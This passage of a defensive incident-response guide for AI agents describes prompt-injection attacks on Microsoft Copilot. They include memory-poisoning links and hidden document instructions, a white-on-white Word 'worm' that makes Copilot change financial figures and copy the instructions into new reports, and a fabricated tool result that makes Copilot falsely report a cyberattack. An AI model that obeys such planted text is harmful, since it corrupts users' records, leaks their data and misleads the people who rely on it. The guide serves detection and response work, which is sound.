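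An agent's memory needs particular care because attackers already target it. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported many real attempts to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants. Some websites had links that opened an assistant with a pre-filled prompt, which included an instruction to remember a company as a preferred supplier. These attempts seem to have been promotional, but a similar memory entry could lead a purchasing agent to trust a fake supplier. Because the links come from the web, a team that searches only email could miss the source.

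Ending the agent's sessions may leave stored instructions in place. PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)* describes a flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in which revoking sessions did not necessarily remove them. Microsoft patched the flaw before its public disclosure.

In June, Microsoft (2026) described how investigators can trace changes to Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory. Copilot records each update in the company's audit logs, and analysts can combine the MemoryUpdated field with their other data. Administrators can use eDiscovery to find and remove AI-related data. Microsoft also screens new memories for injected instructions and checks whether each explicit request to save one matches what the user wanted.

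Microsoft gave a hypothetical example of why the search has to go back further than the first visible harm. A user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant does nothing. Days later, an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant saves a memory entry that gives the attacker updates to the user's schedule. An investigator who looked only at the later conversation would not find the hostile document. Microsoft says it aims to make the whole chain traceable, from the source content to the memory and its later influence.

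### The Copilot for Word worm

A case from July 2026 shows how hard it can be to clean files that an AI system has written. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) described an attack in which instructions hidden in one document made Copilot for Word alter a second document and copy the instructions into it. The second document could then do the same to a third, even if the first was gone.

In one researcher's example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a compromised website and uses it as source material for a financial report. Copilot follows instructions hidden in the analysis, changing the company's figures and hiding the same instructions in the report. When a colleague uses that report to write another, the new report also contains the instructions. His demonstration halved the figures, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*.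 Copilot could also find a hostile file on its own while searching the user's OneDrive.

The instructions were in white, eight-point text on a white page, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Copilot removed the formatting before passing the text to the model, so the model read words that the employee couldn't see. The spread of the instructions depends on people using Copilot. In *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, Smith emphasised that the test did not show that merely receiving or previewing a document infects a computer.

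Willison (2026) called Måløy's attack the first white-on-white attack he had seen that deliberately copied itself. Måløy pointed to an earlier self-copying attack, Morris II, which researchers demonstrated in AI email assistants. He described his own as one of the first publicly demonstrated attacks to spread through documents during normal use of a major office product.

Måløy's account gives this record of Microsoft's response:

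| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reported the attack, with videos and the prompts he had used |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and began work on a mitigation |
| 3 April | Microsoft released a new version of the editing feature |
| 9 April | Måløy found that his original wording no longer worked, then succeeded with a different instruction |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
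| 15 July | Måløy reproduced the attack with GPT-5.6, the newest model then available |
| 28 July | Måløy published, after a coordination period of 144 days |

Neither mitigation stopped this kind of attack. The first blocked one wording, and the second relied on a better model to resist the instructions. When Måløy published, he wrote that no robust mitigation was available and that customers couldn't fully solve the problem themselves. He left out the exact prompts but disclosed the attack, arguing that secrecy would have left companies just as exposed and unable to make an informed decision. Telepolis' *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie* reported that a further fix was in preparation.

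Microsoft credited Måløy among the researchers whose reports informed its June account of memory protection. That account came out before the Word disclosure and covers instructions that can persist in memory rather than in Word files. Text that Copilot copies into a Word file isn't a memory update, so an analyst who checked only the MemoryUpdated field would miss it.

Måløy recommends treating outside documents as untrusted, reviewing attachments before Copilot reads them, and checking Copilot's output before anyone reuses or shares it. A reviewer would need to view an attachment as plain text, because an instruction written in white on a white page looks like empty space. Checking a report's figures against the company's accounts may be more reliable, since it can reveal the damage even if the reviewer misses the instruction.

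### Tracing the copies

To find infected documents, a team can start with the first hostile file, list everything Copilot created or edited after reading it, and repeat the search for each infected document it finds. This requires audit records of the files the agent read and changed, so it works only as far back as the company keeps those records. The records won't show copies that someone sent to another company or pasted by hand.

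The number of carriers grows or shrinks according to

R = n × p

where *n* is the average number of new documents for which each carrier serves as source material before someone removes it, and *p* is the chance that the instruction copies itself each time. If employees use each carrier for four documents and the instruction copies itself half the time, R is 2, and one carrier leads to two more, then four, then eight. If the team removes carriers quickly enough that employees use each one only once, R falls to 0.5 and the spread dies out. These figures are invented, and nobody has published values of *n* or *p* for a real company.

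Acting quickly matters more than finding every infected copy on the first day. The team can hide suspected files from the agent's index within minutes and inspect them later. Telepolis reports that Måløy has proposed attaching a record to each generated document, listing its sources and the changes the model made. This wouldn't prevent infection, but it would make it easier to trace during the inspection.

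The team also has to correct the false content. A report with halved figures remains wrong after someone deletes the hidden text. Its owner should restore the figures from the accounts, tell everyone who received the report, and check any decisions based on it.

### When only the provider can see or repair the fault

On Tuesday afternoon, the purchasing company cannot tell what its agent sent out because the web request left from the provider's servers. The provider has the request's full address and supplies it the next morning. If the provider had taken a week or kept no record, the company would have had to assume that the agent had sent out all three contracts.

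The coalition recommends that contracts define incident responsibilities across cloud services, model providers and the tools that connect them. For a mail agent, the contract could require the provider to have a contact available at any hour, preserve a task's records on request, supply them by a deadline, and promptly report flaws. A customer that first asks for these things during an incident affecting thousands of others will get little attention.

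Customers also depend on the provider for repairs, though they sometimes have to complete the repairs themselves. According to Microsoft's advisory for CVE-2026-42895, a tampering flaw in Copilot, customers don't need to do anything to resolve it.

iTnews describes two other Copilot flaws that Måløy found in 2026. One let a malicious web page save an unwanted memory that followed the victim until someone deleted it, and Microsoft repaired it for every customer. The other, CVE-2026-55145, let outside emails manipulate Copilot in Outlook, and its fix works only if the customer has switched on the external sender flag in Exchange Online. A team that assumed every cloud repair was automatic would have remained exposed.

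In demonstrating the Outlook flaw, Måløy also used a fabricated tool result to make Copilot report that the organisation was under cyberattack. The team should therefore confirm any incident from the logs, even when the agent reports it first.

Microsoft said EchoLeak had not affected its customers (Fortune, 2025), but to check this, a customer would have needed its own Copilot records from before the fix.

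How soon customers learn of a flaw varies a lot. McCann (2026), in *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*, reports that the security firm Varonis published details of the Copilot flaw SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) days after Microsoft patched it. In the Word case, Måløy published 119 days after Microsoft confirmed the flaw, and it could still be exploited when customers learned of it.

The status summary in Måløy's disclosure also gives no CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track flaws. A team that relied on a CVE database for warnings could have missed the Word attack. Someone should also follow the provider's notices and the researchers who study its products, and record each relevant flaw, using an internal number if it has no public one.

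### Whom to notify, and by when

Legal duties depend mainly on what the company does and what data the incident affected. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, its NIS2 directive covers important sectors such as energy and health, and its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms. The EU's AI Act adds a duty for makers of high-risk AI systems. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a disclosure rule for listed companies.

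| Rule | What triggers a report | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| NIS2, Article 23 | A significant incident, such as one that could cause severe disruption or financial loss | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that notice |
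| DORA | An incident that the firm classifies as major | 4 hours after classification and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware, with later reports |
| SEC, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material | Four business days after that judgement |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Usually 15 days after becoming aware, and sooner for the gravest cases |

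An ordinary mail agent can cause an incident that falls under the GDPR, because most mail contains personal data. The leaked contract names the supplier's staff, so the purchasing company has to assess the risk to them. If the company first becomes reasonably certain of the leak when the provider's record arrives on Wednesday at 11:00, the 72-hour notification period ends on Saturday at 11:00. Counting from Tuesday's alert would be safer. Altering personal data can also be a breach, so the false figures in a Word report could count if they concerned individuals.

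NIS2 and DORA apply to a company because of its business, regardless of which software caused the incident. One leaked supplier contract may well be too small to meet their reporting thresholds or to be material to a listed company's investors, but a leak from the whole contract library might be large enough.

The AI Act's duty to report incidents will seldom apply to a mail agent, because summarising mail and drafting replies doesn't normally make a system high-risk. Using an agent to rank job applicants can, however. The duty then falls mainly on the system's provider, and the company using the system has to inform the provider.

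In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours, requiring reports only for breaches likely to create a high risk, and postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules. Because the rules are changing, a playbook should give the date a lawyer last checked its deadlines. The Coalition for Secure AI also lists US rules for critical infrastructure and health data, and notes that all 50 states have breach laws. A supplier's contract may require the company to report a leak of the supplier's prices even if the law doesn't.

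### Restoring the agent in stages

The coalition recommends restoring service in phases, with agreed criteria, approvals and closer monitoring. The purchasing agent could return in four steps:

1. It reads internal mail and a small set of purchasing files, with no memory and no way to send anything.
2. It summarises mail from known suppliers.
3. It drafts replies, which the manager sends.
4. It sends replies to approved suppliers again.

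Before each step in restoring the agent's access, testers retry the original attack and some variants, and the owner approves the added access. A few days of ordinary work at each step should show whether the new limits are practical. The agent shouldn't regain access to contracts and open web lookups together, because the combination made the leak possible.

If the provider has no patch, the company has to decide whether the agent is still worth using. It could keep Copilot for Word, for example, but forbid employees to use outside documents as source material. If the company can't enforce that rule, some documents carrying the attack will get through, and the owner should accept that risk in writing or remove the feature from teams that prepare financial reports.

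### Reviewing the response and practising it

The coalition advises holding the review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident and using it to determine whether the cause was a design flaw, a badly implemented control, an operational failure or a new technique. In the purchasing case, the main cause was a design flaw. The agent needed a few delivery-tracking sites, but the company had let it open any web page. The coalition wants each improvement to have an owner and a deadline. Similarly, OpenAI's "learn" stage involves using the incident to update the company's policies and tests.

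The coalition recommends discussion exercises every quarter, with different scenarios and staff from across the company. It also recommends practical drills in which people analyse logs, test containment and measure their response times. OpenAI advises running drills before giving agents broad autonomy, including drills for a compromised capability and for an attempt to transfer sensitive data.

There is no good evidence yet that these playbooks shorten incidents or limit the damage. OpenAI gives no measurements for its four stages, and the coalition's prompt injection and memory playbooks contain steps but no results. Measuring the effect would require comparing real incidents at companies with and without a playbook, but companies have published very little about attacks on their mail agents. The advice is based mostly on experience with other kinds of breach, where stopping the activity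 and removing access are also the first priorities.

A drill can show whether a team can carry out the response steps. Testers could plant a harmless message with a unique phrase in 20 test mailboxes and let a test agent copy the phrase into a few files and a memory entry. They would then measure how long after the alert the team stopped the task, how long it took until every service refused the agent's tokens, and what share of the planted messages and copies the team found. A team that stopped the task in four minutes but found only 17 of the 20 messages would know to improve its mailbox search, because each of the remaining three could start the incident again.
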